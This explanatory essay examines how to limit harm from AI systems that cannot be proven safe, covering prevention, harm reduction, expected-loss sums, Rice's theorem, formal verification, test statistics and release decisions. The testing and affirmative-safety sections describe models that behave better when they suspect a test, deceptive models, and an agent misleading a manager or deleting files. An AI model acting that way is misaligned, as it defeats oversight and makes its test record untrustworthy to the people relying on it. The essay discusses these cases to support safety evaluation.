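# Prevention, harm reduction and post-incident mitigation for AI systems that cannot be proven safe

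## Three kinds of protection and where each one acts

A general-purpose AI system is a program that can do many kinds of work, such as writing text, producing software or answering medical questions. Its core is a model, a very large set of numbers called parameters, which a computer adjusts during training until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. Developers do not write the resulting behaviour rule by rule, and nobody has proved that such a system will never cause serious harm. A system is *proven safe* only if a mathematical proof shows that it meets a stated safety requirement under stated assumptions. Passing tests, even thousands of them, does not prove a system safe in this sense.

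Companies build and release these systems anyway, and there are three ways to protect people. *Prevention* makes a harmful event less likely, including by deciding not to build or release a system. *Harm reduction* limits the immediate damage once a system starts behaving harmfully or someone starts using it harmfully. *Post-incident mitigation* then reduces the lasting effects of that damage. The people responsible notify victims, repair what they can, withdraw the product, investigate and pay compensation. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains with all the chosen measures in place.

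Here, *mitigation* on its own covers both harm reduction and post-incident mitigation. Climate policy uses the word for cutting emissions, which is prevention, and AI researchers often apply it to any safety measure. Other vocabularies divide the response after a harm into more categories. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of the chains of companies behind AI products, distinguishes recourse, which halts the harm, from repair, which corrects it, and reparation, which compensates for it.

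How many of these measures are available depends on how the developer supplies the model. A *hosted model* runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can change it or switch it off for everyone. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters the developer has published, so anyone can copy them, run them privately and remove the safeguards. The developer cannot recall the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the most capable closed ones, depending on the ability. An *AI agent* carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running programs or using websites. It can cause harm directly, for example by deleting files, whereas a chatbot's bad advice usually causes harm only if a person acts on it.

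Interest in the measures that come after prevention has grown quickly. The 2025 edition of the Singapore agenda covered assessing risk, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling them after deployment. In July 2026 Casper and colleagues added a fourth part, societal resilience, arguing that the growing number of incidents shows prevention alone is insufficient. They also write that existing methods could have prevented many of the recent incidents. This makes the incidents weaker evidence about the limits of prevention, since some of them show only that companies did not use the methods available.

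### The steps between a model and a lasting loss

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes harm from AI as a causal chain of five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Its running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a message designed to trick a particular person into giving access to a computer system. A developer trains a general-purpose model (development). The model becomes available to many users, including criminals (diffusion). One criminal uses it to write phishing messages automatically (use) and gets into the files of an arms manufacturer (initial harm). The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which uses them to copy a weapon or find its weaknesses, and people die as a result (impact). The chain also covers accidents, where nobody intends harm but somebody uses a system in a way that carries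 a worrying chance of it.

The initial harm corresponds to the *harmful event*, the first moment when an AI system's behaviour or use injures someone or violates their rights. Bernardi and colleagues count such an event as a harm even if compensation later leaves the victim better off than before.

Somebody can intervene ahead of every step, and the chain gives each intervention its place:

| Step that the measure acts on | Name in Bernardi and colleagues | Kind of protection | In the phishing case |
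|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Development intervention | Prevention | The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests more often |
| Diffusion | Diffusion intervention | Prevention | The developer offers the model only as a hosted service and removes customers who break its terms |
| Use | Avoidance | Prevention | The manufacturer makes the names and contact details of its staff harder to find |
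| Initial harm | Defence | Harm reduction | Software warns staff of suspicious e-mails; very few employees can open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval |
| Impact | Remedy | Post-incident mitigation | The stolen files include some false documents; the government makes it less attractive for engineers with unwritten know-how to work for the buyer |

A measure's row depends on the point at which it takes effect, not on when someone put it in place. The manufacturer has to plant its false documents before the break-in, but they take effect afterwards, when the foreign state tries to build from them. A court imposes punishment after the harm, but Bernardi and colleagues classify it as avoidance because the threat of it discourages the criminal beforehand.

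The defence row is hard to classify. If the warning leads an employee to delete the e-mail, no harmful event takes place, just as with prevention. Defence is listed under harm reduction here because it starts to work only once somebody is misusing the system. This overlap hardly matters when sorting measures, but it affects calculations that use them.

Bernardi and colleagues divide the measures at a different point, between diffusion and use. They call measures before that point capability-modifying and those after it adaptation, and they argue that capability-modifying measures will become less effective as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, took at least $4.6 million worth of computing in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. They cite an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56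 models with more computing than GPT-3. With so many developers, some will leave the safeguards out, and some governments will let them. Capability-modifying measures also block legitimate uses. A model that refuses questions about viruses may hinder a would-be terrorist, but it also keeps medical students from getting answers.

This is a good argument for expecting less from the early steps over time, but it doesn't show that the later steps can compensate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) surveys measures for resisting, absorbing, recovering from and adapting to harm from AI, from media literacy courses to offline backups, and finds little concrete evidence on how well most of them work against AI risks. Some measures, such as company procedures for responding to cyberattacks, are fairly mature, while others, such as software for detecting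 AI-generated content, are still at an early stage.

### The same three phases on the road

The division into before, during and after comes from the study of injuries. In *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, written in the late 1960s, the American physician William Haddon traced the idea to Hugh De Haven, a pilot who had survived a serious crash in the First World War and could not understand why other people died in much milder ones. In 1942 De Haven published an analysis of people who had survived falls of up to 150 feet. Small research groups followed up his work and concluded that the body can survive most of the impacts that were then killing motorists if something around it absorbs the force. Until then, nearly everyone had thought the task was to prevent crashes. Haddon did not dispute that crash prevention mattered, but he thought it was far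 too narrow a goal.

Haddon's pre-crash phase covers whatever makes a crash more likely, and regular brake inspection is a measure that acts there. The crash phase covers whether people are hurt, and how badly. For about seventy years, manufacturers had fitted steering shafts that pointed at the driver's chest like a spear. In 1966, three of the four big American companies introduced energy-absorbing shafts, which preliminary research suggested were reducing driver injuries and deaths by 70 to 80 per cent. The post-crash phase is about keeping survivors alive, which depends on ambulances. In a survey of 133 cities and towns that Haddon quotes, fewer than 60 per cent specified what first-aid equipment an ambulance had to carry.

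Haddon later turned the phases into a table, now known as the Haddon matrix. The rows are pre-event, event and post-event. The columns are the human being, the "vehicle" (whatever carries the harmful force, such as a car or a hot rivet) and the environment. *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980) includes a matrix for a factory machine. From top to bottom, the vehicle column lists a shield over the moving parts, an automatic shut-off for when the machine catches a worker, and an emergency release that frees the worker's hand. The environment column lists better supervision, alarms that other people can set off, and medical care. A planner can check each cell for what already exists, what it costs and what is missing.

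Haddon remarked that reducing damage often does not require fully understanding its causes, which matters a good deal for systems that nobody fully understands. Pasteurising milk protects the people who drink it even if no one knows which germ was in it, and residents can leave the neighbourhood of a burning chemical plant before anyone has identified the fumes. Similarly, a provider that cannot explain why its agent has begun deleting customers' files can still cut off the agent's access to them.

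Road safety research also gives reason to be wary of measures that rely on people behaving well. Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, preferred what they called passive protection, which works without any effort from the person it protects. A careful trial of professionally made television messages found no increase in seat belt use. Buzzers and warning lights had no substantial effect either, because most people found ways round them. Cars that would not start until the front-seat occupants had dealt with their belts did better, but only about half of their drivers wore one, against a quarter in other cars. Anti-phishing training looks rather like the television campaign because it relies on every employee being alert every day, whereas limiting who can open sensitive files requires much less effort from them.

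The analogy is weakest on numbers. Haddon could point to more than four million Americans injured on the roads each year, and could estimate that at least one car in five would at some time be in a crash that injured an occupant. This countered the claim that crashes were too rare to design for. Travelwest's *Kinetic Energy Management, Haddon's Matrix, and Road Safety* includes an estimate that American vehicle standards saved 328,551 lives between 1960 and 2002. Those standards cover brakes and lights as well as belts and steering columns, so the total does not separate one phase from another. AI has no comparable figures, and Bengio and colleagues report that systematic data on how common and severe the harms are remains limited for most risks.

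### Comparing the three in one sum

Baker and Haddon had little patience with the saying that a safety measure is worth it if it saves just one life. If the same money would save two lives somewhere else, it is not. Comparing measures requires a common scale, and the usual one is expected loss, the average loss over a great many repetitions of the same situation:

Expected loss = p × [H(1 − c) + D(1 − m)]

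Prevention lowers p, the probability of a harmful event within some period, such as a year. Harm reduction removes a share c of the immediate harm H, and post-incident mitigation removes a share m of the later damage D. H and D are both expressed in money, before any mitigation, and c and m each lie between 0 and 1.

In an invented example, a company runs an AI agent that handles customer records. The chance of a harmful event is 2% a year. Such an event would do $10 million of immediate harm and $40 million of later damage, and the company has no mitigation.

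| Measure | Calculation (millions of dollars) | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 × (10 + 40) | 1.0 million |
| Prevention halves p | 0.01 × (10 + 40) | 0.5 million |
| Harm reduction sets c to one half | 0.02 × (5 + 40) | 0.9 million |
| Post-incident mitigation sets m to one half | 0.02 × (10 + 20) | 0.6 million |

Because p multiplies the whole loss, halving it halves the total however the loss is split between H and D. The order of the other two results depends entirely on that split, and would reverse with 40 million of immediate harm and 10 million of later damage. These results don't show that prevention is the best choice, because the formula leaves out the cost of each measure and the benefits it sacrifices. Halving p, for example, might mean giving up half of what the agent is useful for.

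Each measure also reduces the value of improving the others. Suppose the company had already brought c to 0.5 and m to 0.9. An event would then cost it 5 million plus 4 million, and the expected loss would be 0.18 million a year. Halving p would save 0.09 million a year instead of 0.5 million. This is why people who disagree about how well mitigation works also tend to disagree about how much prevention to demand.

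All of this treats p as known, but for a new AI system it may be little better than a guess. If p in the example could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.2, the expected loss without mitigation could be anywhere from 0.1 million to 10 million. The value of p also changes as people find new uses for a system, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues for a similar reason that society should monitor the effects of AI continuously instead of relying on a single certificate. The values of c and m are hardly better known. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a standard way of measuring how vulnerable and how resilient a society is to advanced AI, which would be a first step toward estimating them.

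The terms also affect one another, which the formula doesn't show. A quick shutdown reduces H and usually leaves less to repair, so it reduces D as well. The e-mail warning that stops a phishing attack outright removes both H and D, so it counts as a reduction in p. What people learn from one event can also lower the probability of the next. For example, Baker and Haddon describe an American system that collected reports of product injuries from 119 emergency rooms every evening and used them to set safety standards. But the ability to repair damage can also increase risk, since a company confident that it can clean up may release a riskier system.

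Money cannot repair some losses. A court can award a sum for a death, but the payment does not restore the person, so m for that part of the damage is close to zero whatever the amount. Expected loss also does not show how large a single loss could be. A 1-in-50,000 chance of losing 50 billion dollars has the same expected loss as the example, 1.0 million dollars a year.

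## What can and cannot be proved about an AI system's safety

If a developer could prove that a particular harmful event will never happen, its probability, p, would be zero and nobody would need to prepare for it. Mathematicians showed decades ago that no single method can check every program. Engineers have still proved particular programs correct, including some large ones, so whether a proof is possible depends largely on the program and the property to be proved.

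### Rice's theorem and what it leaves open

The difficulty starts with the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If such a program existed, called Check, a programmer could use it to write another, called Contrary. Contrary reads the text of any program and uses Check to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text. Contrary then runs for ever if Check's output is "it stops", and stops if the output is "it runs for ever". When Contrary is run on its own text, either output from Check is wrong, so Check cannot exist.

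No general method can tell whether a program will eventually stop, which is known as the halting problem. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to program behaviour in general. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, illustrates the idea with a program that amounts to "solve this puzzle, then open the safe", where opening the safe is forbidden. For any program M and input w, one can write a new program that runs M on w with no outward sign and opens the safe if that run ever stops. The new program is safe exactly when M runs for ever on w. Anyone with a general method for telling safe programs from unsafe ones could therefore apply it to the new program and solve the halting problem.

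Gumbau Mezquita (2026) shows in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the same trick works for other kinds of behaviour. If a program that does nothing lacks the property in question, we choose a program P that has it. The new program silently runs M on w and, if M stops, behaves exactly like P. If M never stops, the new program never does anything, so it has the property exactly when M stops. If doing nothing counts as having the property, as it does for safety, we choose a P that lacks it, and the new program then lacks the property exactly when M stops.

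Rice's theorem applies to any property that depends only on what a program does and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program and in finite time, whether it has such a property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length.

The theorem does not rule out a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". Linux has such a checker for small programs that extend the core of the operating system. It accepts those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some harmless ones. The theorem also permits a proof about one particular program, or about a program designed to be easy to verify. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert, a realistic compiler from 2005 that its developers proved correct, among the first major successes. A compiler translates the code people write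 into instructions for a processor. Even Yampolskiy (2020), who argues in *On Controllability of AI* that people can make AI safer but never completely safe, accepts that they can verify a program that plays noughts and crosses.

Unlike programs in general, a language model with fixed parameters isn't subject to the halting argument, because it carries out a limited number of operations for each token (the unit of text it reads and writes) and stops at a length limit. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can settle whether a fixed, finite system is safe, but the size of the search is a problem. A model that distinguishes 100,000 tokens can receive 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts, a million times the number of chess positions, which Gumbau Mezquita puts at about 10⁴⁴.

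### Checking the programs that an AI agent writes

Rice's theorem matters more once an AI agent writes its own programs and asks to run them. Pérez-Acle studies this case, in which a gatekeeper reads each program and decides whether it may run. Every decision needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

If a program breaks a prohibition such as "never open the safe", someone who watches it for long enough will see the violation and can prove it. No such method can confirm that all safe programs are safe, because a program that has kept the safe closed for a thousand steps may open it on the next. For confidentiality, no method can confirm every violation either. Suppose a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds. If one version of the report is longer than the other so far, the difference may be a leak, or the shorter version may just be unfinished.

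With a time limit, the gatekeeper can answer every such question by running the program in an isolated environment until the time is up. But a checker that is always right cannot be much faster than that, because a program can run the checker on its own text and, if the verdict arrives early enough, do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

Few ordinary programs behave like this. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. An 8-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions, but it missed 30.2% of those with 24. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none. These low rates are reassuring only if nobody is trying to get past the gatekeeper. One short program searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program passed every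 test up to a million steps, but whether it is safe depends on the conjecture, which Pérez-Acle treats as an open problem.

The gatekeeper can still restrict admission to programs of a simple, recognisable form, or require each program to come with a proof. It can also intercept a forbidden action when the program attempts it, though this is more harm reduction than proof. Whoever writes the rules can also choose ones that can be checked from a finite record of what the program did. One example is "Obtains a signed approval before any other action", because once the program has complied, no later action can break the rule.

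### Systems that change themselves

A proof about one version of a system might not hold for the next. Gumbau Mezquita describes self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor, and proves that for some such rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next step will change its safety status. The paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

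The proof doesn't quite support this. An unsafe program that stays unsafe also keeps its status, so part of the difficulty is telling whether the program is safe in the first place. In the paper's example, the rule turns every safe program into an unsafe one. Anyone who knows that the current version is safe therefore knows that the next one will be unsafe, so the question is decidable in that case.

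A simpler argument shows that no procedure can determine, for every safe system that modifies itself, whether its next version will also be safe. A system could do nothing at present except store the text of another program, then become that program at its next modification. The present version is safe, but checking the next one requires deciding whether the stored program is safe, and no procedure can do that for every program.

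A system that never stops changing can still be proved safe in some cases. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that just adds one polite phrase a day to a list will never open the safe. Gumbau Mezquita allows for this in a later passage on limiting self-modification to a small set of permitted changes, and also points out that the theorem does not show that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

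### Claims that safe AI is impossible

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) goes much further and offers five mathematical arguments that AI cannot be both highly capable and safe, but this conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions.

To show that checking safety can be intractable, Yao takes a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables and constructs a system that behaves safely on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. The system is perfectly safe only if all 2^m inputs make the formula true, and computer scientists know of no fast general method for checking that. The result applies when the tolerated share of unsafe inputs is below 1 in 2^m. Yao writes that high-stakes uses require a tolerance of about one in a billion and that checking is intractable at that level. But one in a billion is below 1 in 2^m only when m is 29 or less, which means at most about 540 million inputs, and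 a computer can try them all. For larger systems the theorem does not cover this tolerance, and a few billion random tests could provide evidence that a system of any size meets it.

Yao defends worst-case reasoning by arguing that capable systems seek out edge cases. This is a good reason to worry about rare inputs. But the theorem shows that some *systems* are very hard to check, and a developer may be able to build a different system that is easier to check.

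Another argument is that safe behaviour is rare. A system with four yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output can behave in 65,536 different ways. If only one of these is safe, the safe share is tiny, and it shrinks very fast as inputs are added. But the argument assumes that only one behaviour is safe. If one of the two outputs is unsafe for just one of the 16 input combinations, half of the behaviours are safe. Even if safe behaviours were rare, that would not show that developers are unlikely to build a safe system, because they do not pick behaviours at random. Language models regularly produce grammatical English, for example, even though very few random strings of letters are grammatical.

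Yao also argues that the safe settings of a network's parameters take up no volume, so training will never find them. The proof relies on small changes that turn a safe system into an unsafe one. But it also describes the safety margin as changing continuously with the parameters, so a system with some margin to spare stays safe under every sufficiently small change, and such systems do take up volume. In Yao's simulation of 50,000 random policies, 0.372%, or about 186, met the safety threshold. The theorem about training takes it as an axiom that the safe settings take up no volume. The statistical argument is that a model can learn to avoid a one-in-a-million disaster only from millions of real-world samples, since fewer would probably not include a single case. This assumes that developers do not write or simulate examples of disasters. Yao gives only short verbal arguments for two further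 claims, that safety rules contain too much information for a network to store and that training for capability works against safety.

In *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025), Yao studies networks that can approximate any continuous function if they are large enough. Yao uses "catastrophe" in a technical sense, to mean an abrupt change in behaviour, and counts every boundary at which a neuron switches on or off as one. In the most common type of network, the slope of the output changes at such a boundary, but the output doesn't jump. By this count, over 40% of the input space of a network with 100 neurons is catastrophically unstable, and the largest safe network has a complexity of about 0.00003, far less than a single neuron. Even a network that gives the same harmless answer to every input would fail this standard if it contained any neurons.

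Yao also infers what these networks must do from what they can represent, but a family of networks that can approximate any continuous function can also approximate very stable ones. Yao's best evidence is adversarial examples, inputs with tiny alterations that make a network give a completely different answer. They are a real and persistent problem, and they show that a network with good average performance can still have failures that an attacker can find. Yao concedes that random inputs rarely trigger such failures. Whether these failures hurt anyone depends on what the network controls.

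### Guaranteed safe AI and proofs about software

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes the opposite research programme, in which developers build AI systems together with a proof of safety. Rice's theorem allows this because it does not rule out proofs about particular systems. The approach needs a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a *specification*, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a chance of less than one in a million that the system causes an unacceptable effect.

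If a simple program can check the proof attached to an AI system's plan, nobody needs to understand how the system arrived at the plan. The proof can even come from an unreliable source. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it hardly matters if a language model writes nonsense when it attempts a proof, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. However, a system that must prove each action safe before taking it cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too long to find.

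The harder problem is writing the world model and the specification. For the customer-records agent in the earlier example, "Never deletes a record without a manager's approval" is easy to express in terms of database commands, but "Never harms a customer" would need a definition of harm and a model of how people react to what the agent writes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) observe in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs take less effort, specification and modelling have become the bottleneck even for ordinary software. Guaranteed safety therefore looks most promising where engineers already have reliable equations, as they do for a power grid, and least promising for open-ended conversation.

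Proofs about ordinary software have become easier to produce. The proofs for the CompCert compiler took eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on generated inputs to try to make it crash, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

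OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how the researchers converted existing crash tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the compiled test program fail, whereas a test would have tried only a sample of these inputs. In the process, it found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the crash tests had missed.

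A proof can cover every possible input without anyone testing them. Suppose a program copies incoming characters into a space that holds 100 of them. Its counter starts at 0 and rises by one with each character, and the program copies a character only if the counter is below 100. The program therefore never writes outside the space, however long the input is.

These proofs cover only code for RISC-V processors, and a program that never crashes can still calculate the wrong result. Claude also proved that one compression program in Linux follows the published standard. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering a complete program on x86, a processor design that is more widely used and harder to model than RISC-V.

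Proofs like these are possible because people can state what each part of the program is supposed to do. Nobody can describe what most of a language model's parameters do precisely enough to use in a proof. A proof that a model never gives harmful answers would also need a formal definition of a harmful answer, and none exists.

Developers can get around part of this by proving things about the software that surrounds the model. The proof treats the model's output as an arbitrary input, just as the library proofs treat a file from a stranger. For the customer-records agent, engineers could prove that no delete command reaches the database without a recorded approval, whatever text the model produces. The guarantee would hold even if the model were trying to cause damage. It would not prevent the model from misleading a manager into approving a deletion, or the agent from sending a customer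 bad advice.

### What a clean test record supports

Developers have to rely mainly on tests to assess the behaviour of the model itself. A single failure proves that the system can fail. A series of tests without failures supports an upper limit on how often it fails, which a short calculation gives.

Let f be the chance of failure in each trial, and suppose that the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the others. The chance of n trials in a row without failure is (1 − f)^n. For a 95% upper bound, find the value of f at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

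(1 − f)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small f, ln(1 − f) is very close to −f, so f is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| Independent trials without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this still allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
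| 3 million | one in a million | 1 |

The bound means that if the true rate were any higher, a clean run this long would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. This is not the same as a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound, which would also depend on what one believed beforehand.

The customer-records agent had a 2% chance of a harmful event each year. If it carries out 10,000 tasks a year, that is about two harmful events per million tasks. Supporting a claim that the rate is this low takes 1.5 million clean trials, or 150 years of the agent's normal work. Developers can run many trials at once, but they have to create realistic tasks for all of them.

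Trials are often not independent, either. Suppose that 300 trials consist of 30 situations, each in ten slightly different wordings, and that the model treats all ten alike. The developer has in effect run 30 trials, which support only "below 10%". Attackers, moreover, do not choose their requests at random. They keep trying until something works and then reuse it, so a failure rate of one in a million on ordinary requests is a poor guide to what they will achieve.

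The trials also have to resemble real use. Models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, and a model that behaves better in those cases can build up a clean record that poorly predicts how it behaves outside tests.

Suppose that in 288 of 300 clean trials, or 96%, a model considered that it might be in a test. The other 12 would support only an upper bound of 22% on its failure rate when it does not consider this. That bound may be too pessimistic, because considering a possibility is not the same as believing it, and the model may behave the same way regardless. The model may also suspect a test in ordinary use, which would make the trials more representative than they seem. The share of trials in which it considers being tested cannot alone settle which of these is true, and more trials of the same kind would not help.

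### Safety cases

Developers therefore have proofs about some of the software, statistical bounds on some of the model's behaviour, and assumptions that connect these to real use. A *safety case* organises them into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The aviation, rail and nuclear industries have long used safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, the evidence for them, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims.

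A safety case for the customer-records agent might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What the argument still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot delete records without approval | A machine-checked proof about the surrounding software | The company runs exactly the version that the proof covers, and managers read what they approve |
| It reveals one customer's data to another in fewer than 1 in 100,000 requests | 300,000 clean trials | The trials are independent and resemble real requests |
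| Staff can stop it within a minute | Timed drills | Staff notice the problem, including at night |

The last column shows the main benefit. A reviewer can pick out the weakest assumption and ask for better evidence, which is hard to do with only a test score. Writing the case may also reveal that nobody has tested something important. But in a long argument, each claim needs very strong support. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each of 20 claims and the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all 20 are true is only 36%.

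Traditional safety cases start from a detailed design and a list of known ways it can fail. As Lee and colleagues explain, AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so the list may never be complete. Evaluators may also have no agreed right answers to measure against and fall back on showing that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, even though nobody certified those. A supplier may also change a model without telling the companies that build on it, which undermines a safety case written for the previous version. Lee and colleagues want developers to update safety cases continuously from tests and monitoring. This keeps the evidence current, but people still have to judge whether the list of hazards is complete enough, whether the tests are realistic, and how much residual risk is acceptable in exchange for the system's benefits.

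## Prevention: deciding whether and how to release a system under doubt

A developer with an incomplete safety case still has to decide whether to release the system, change it, offer it to a few customers or withhold it. Regulators have faced similar choices for decades with chemicals, medicines and genetically modified crops. They often argue about these choices in terms of the precautionary principle, a phrase people use to mean two different things.

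### The precautionary principle

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" against it. This is the weak form of the principle. It doesn't oblige anyone to ban anything, and it doesn't cover measures that cost far more than they are worth. A government that applied it to AI could not reject a testing requirement merely because nobody had yet proved a model dangerous.

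The strong form of the precautionary principle prohibits an activity until someone has shown that it is safe. The World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, comes close to this, stating that risky activities should not proceed if their possible harmful effects are not fully understood. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. For general-purpose AI, the strong form amounts to a ban for now, because nobody can show that such a system is safe in every use.

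The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong form of the principle, taken seriously, forbids every option. Suppose a regulator keeps a new medicine off the market until it is sure about the side effects, and some patients die of the disease the medicine would have treated. Approving the medicine and delaying it both carry risks that nobody has ruled out, so the principle prohibits both. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice the risks of new things more readily than the risks they already live with. Similarly, a company that withholds a model good at finding security flaws prevents criminals from using it, but some of the flaws the model would have found stay open.

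A common reply is to apply the strong form only to catastrophic or irreversible harm. Sunstein accepts a version of this in *Laws of Fear* (2005), for when regulators cannot put probabilities on the worst outcomes. The principle then no longer forbids every option, because usually only one could end in catastrophe. If a company delays a medical chatbot by a year, patients lose a year of its help, but nobody can undo a pandemic that began with a model's advice on making a virus.

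The philosopher Stephen Gardiner set stricter conditions in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Decision-makers should choose the option with the least bad worst case if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain beyond that option's guaranteed minimum, and find the worst outcomes of the alternatives unacceptable. The condition about gains is hard to meet for AI, because someone who expects a new model to speed up cancer research cares a great deal about the gains.

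Sunstein's objection also applies if delay itself could be catastrophic. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI, such as systems that protect infrastructure or stop rogue agents as they act (quoted in Willison, 2026). He adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". The argument is serious, although Pachocki's company sells the models. It is a better argument for giving a new model to the people who run the defences than for giving it to everyone at once.

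### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes a middle course. A regulator would list the kinds of large-scale harm that concern it and set a maximum acceptable risk for each. Before going ahead, a developer would have to present evidence that its work stays below every limit. Unlike the strong precautionary principle, this approach does not require the developer to remove all doubt.

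This approach is modelled on nuclear power. American reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. For AI, the paper suggests limits of 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons made with AI and for a widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. These numbers are only illustrative and have no time period. It also matters a good deal whether a limit applies to each model or to the whole industry. If developers released 50 models in a year, each with an independent risk of 1 in 100,000, the combined risk would be about 1 in 2,000.

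Developers could offer evidence about a system's behaviour. In a "sandwiching" experiment, for example, a novice trains an AI system by giving it feedback, and an expert then checks whether it has learned the task or only learned to satisfy the novice. Developers could also offer evidence about the model's internal workings. They might have to pick out a deceptive model from a group that all give the same answers, using only tools that examine the models' internals. Regulators could also ask for proofs about the design and evidence about the organisation, including its ability to respond to an emergency.

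Such evidence probably could not support a figure like 1 in 100,000. Reactor engineers can estimate risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but a language model has no comparable parts. By the rule of three, supporting the figure through testing would take 300,000 independent trials without a failure. Nobody can run that many trials of a global loss of control, so the figure would depend heavily on expert judgement.

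The burden of proof would still matter because it determines what happens when evidence is missing. If a regulator has to prove danger before it can intervene, a company can release a model that nobody has studied properly. Under affirmative safety, the company has to wait. This gives it a reason to pay for the missing research, though it also favours companies large enough to afford it.

### What waiting is worth

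An invented example shows when a delay is worthwhile. A company could use a new system for two periods. If the system is safe, it earns 10 in each period of use. There is a 10% chance that it is unsafe, in which case releasing it earns nothing and causes damage of 100. The company can release it now, or wait one period, learn whether it is safe, and release it only if it is.

| Decision | Calculation | Expected value |
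|---|---|---|
| Release now, damage of 100 | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 | 8 |
| Wait one period and learn the truth | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Release now, damage repairable at a cost of 20 | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 | 16 |

Waiting gives up an expected gain of 9 in the first period but avoids an expected loss of 10, so it is better by 1. If most of the damage can be repaired, releasing now is better by 7. The two options are equally good when the damage is 90. Economists have studied this kind of choice since Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that an irreversible step has a disadvantage that is easy to overlook, because whoever takes it can no longer use what they learn later.

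A small change in the probability reverses the decision. With a 9% chance that the system is unsafe, releasing now is worth 9.2 and waiting is worth 9.1. Nobody can tell 9% from 10% for a new AI system, so the size of the worst case may be a better guide. If the damage were 1,000, with a 10% chance that the system is unsafe, releasing now would be worth −82, while waiting would still be worth 9.

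Waiting is only worth 9 because the company learns the truth. If it learned nothing, it would face the same 10% risk with only one period of earnings left. Releasing then would be worth 9 − 10 = −1, so it would do better never to release, and the wait would have gained it nothing. Now suppose that the company spends the first period on a test that passes every safe system and catches a share s of unsafe ones. Waiting, and then releasing if the system passes, is worth

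0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × (1 − s) × 100 = 10s − 1

This exceeds 8 only if s is above 0.9, so in this example a test that misses more than one in ten unsafe systems is not worth the delay. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test lowers s.

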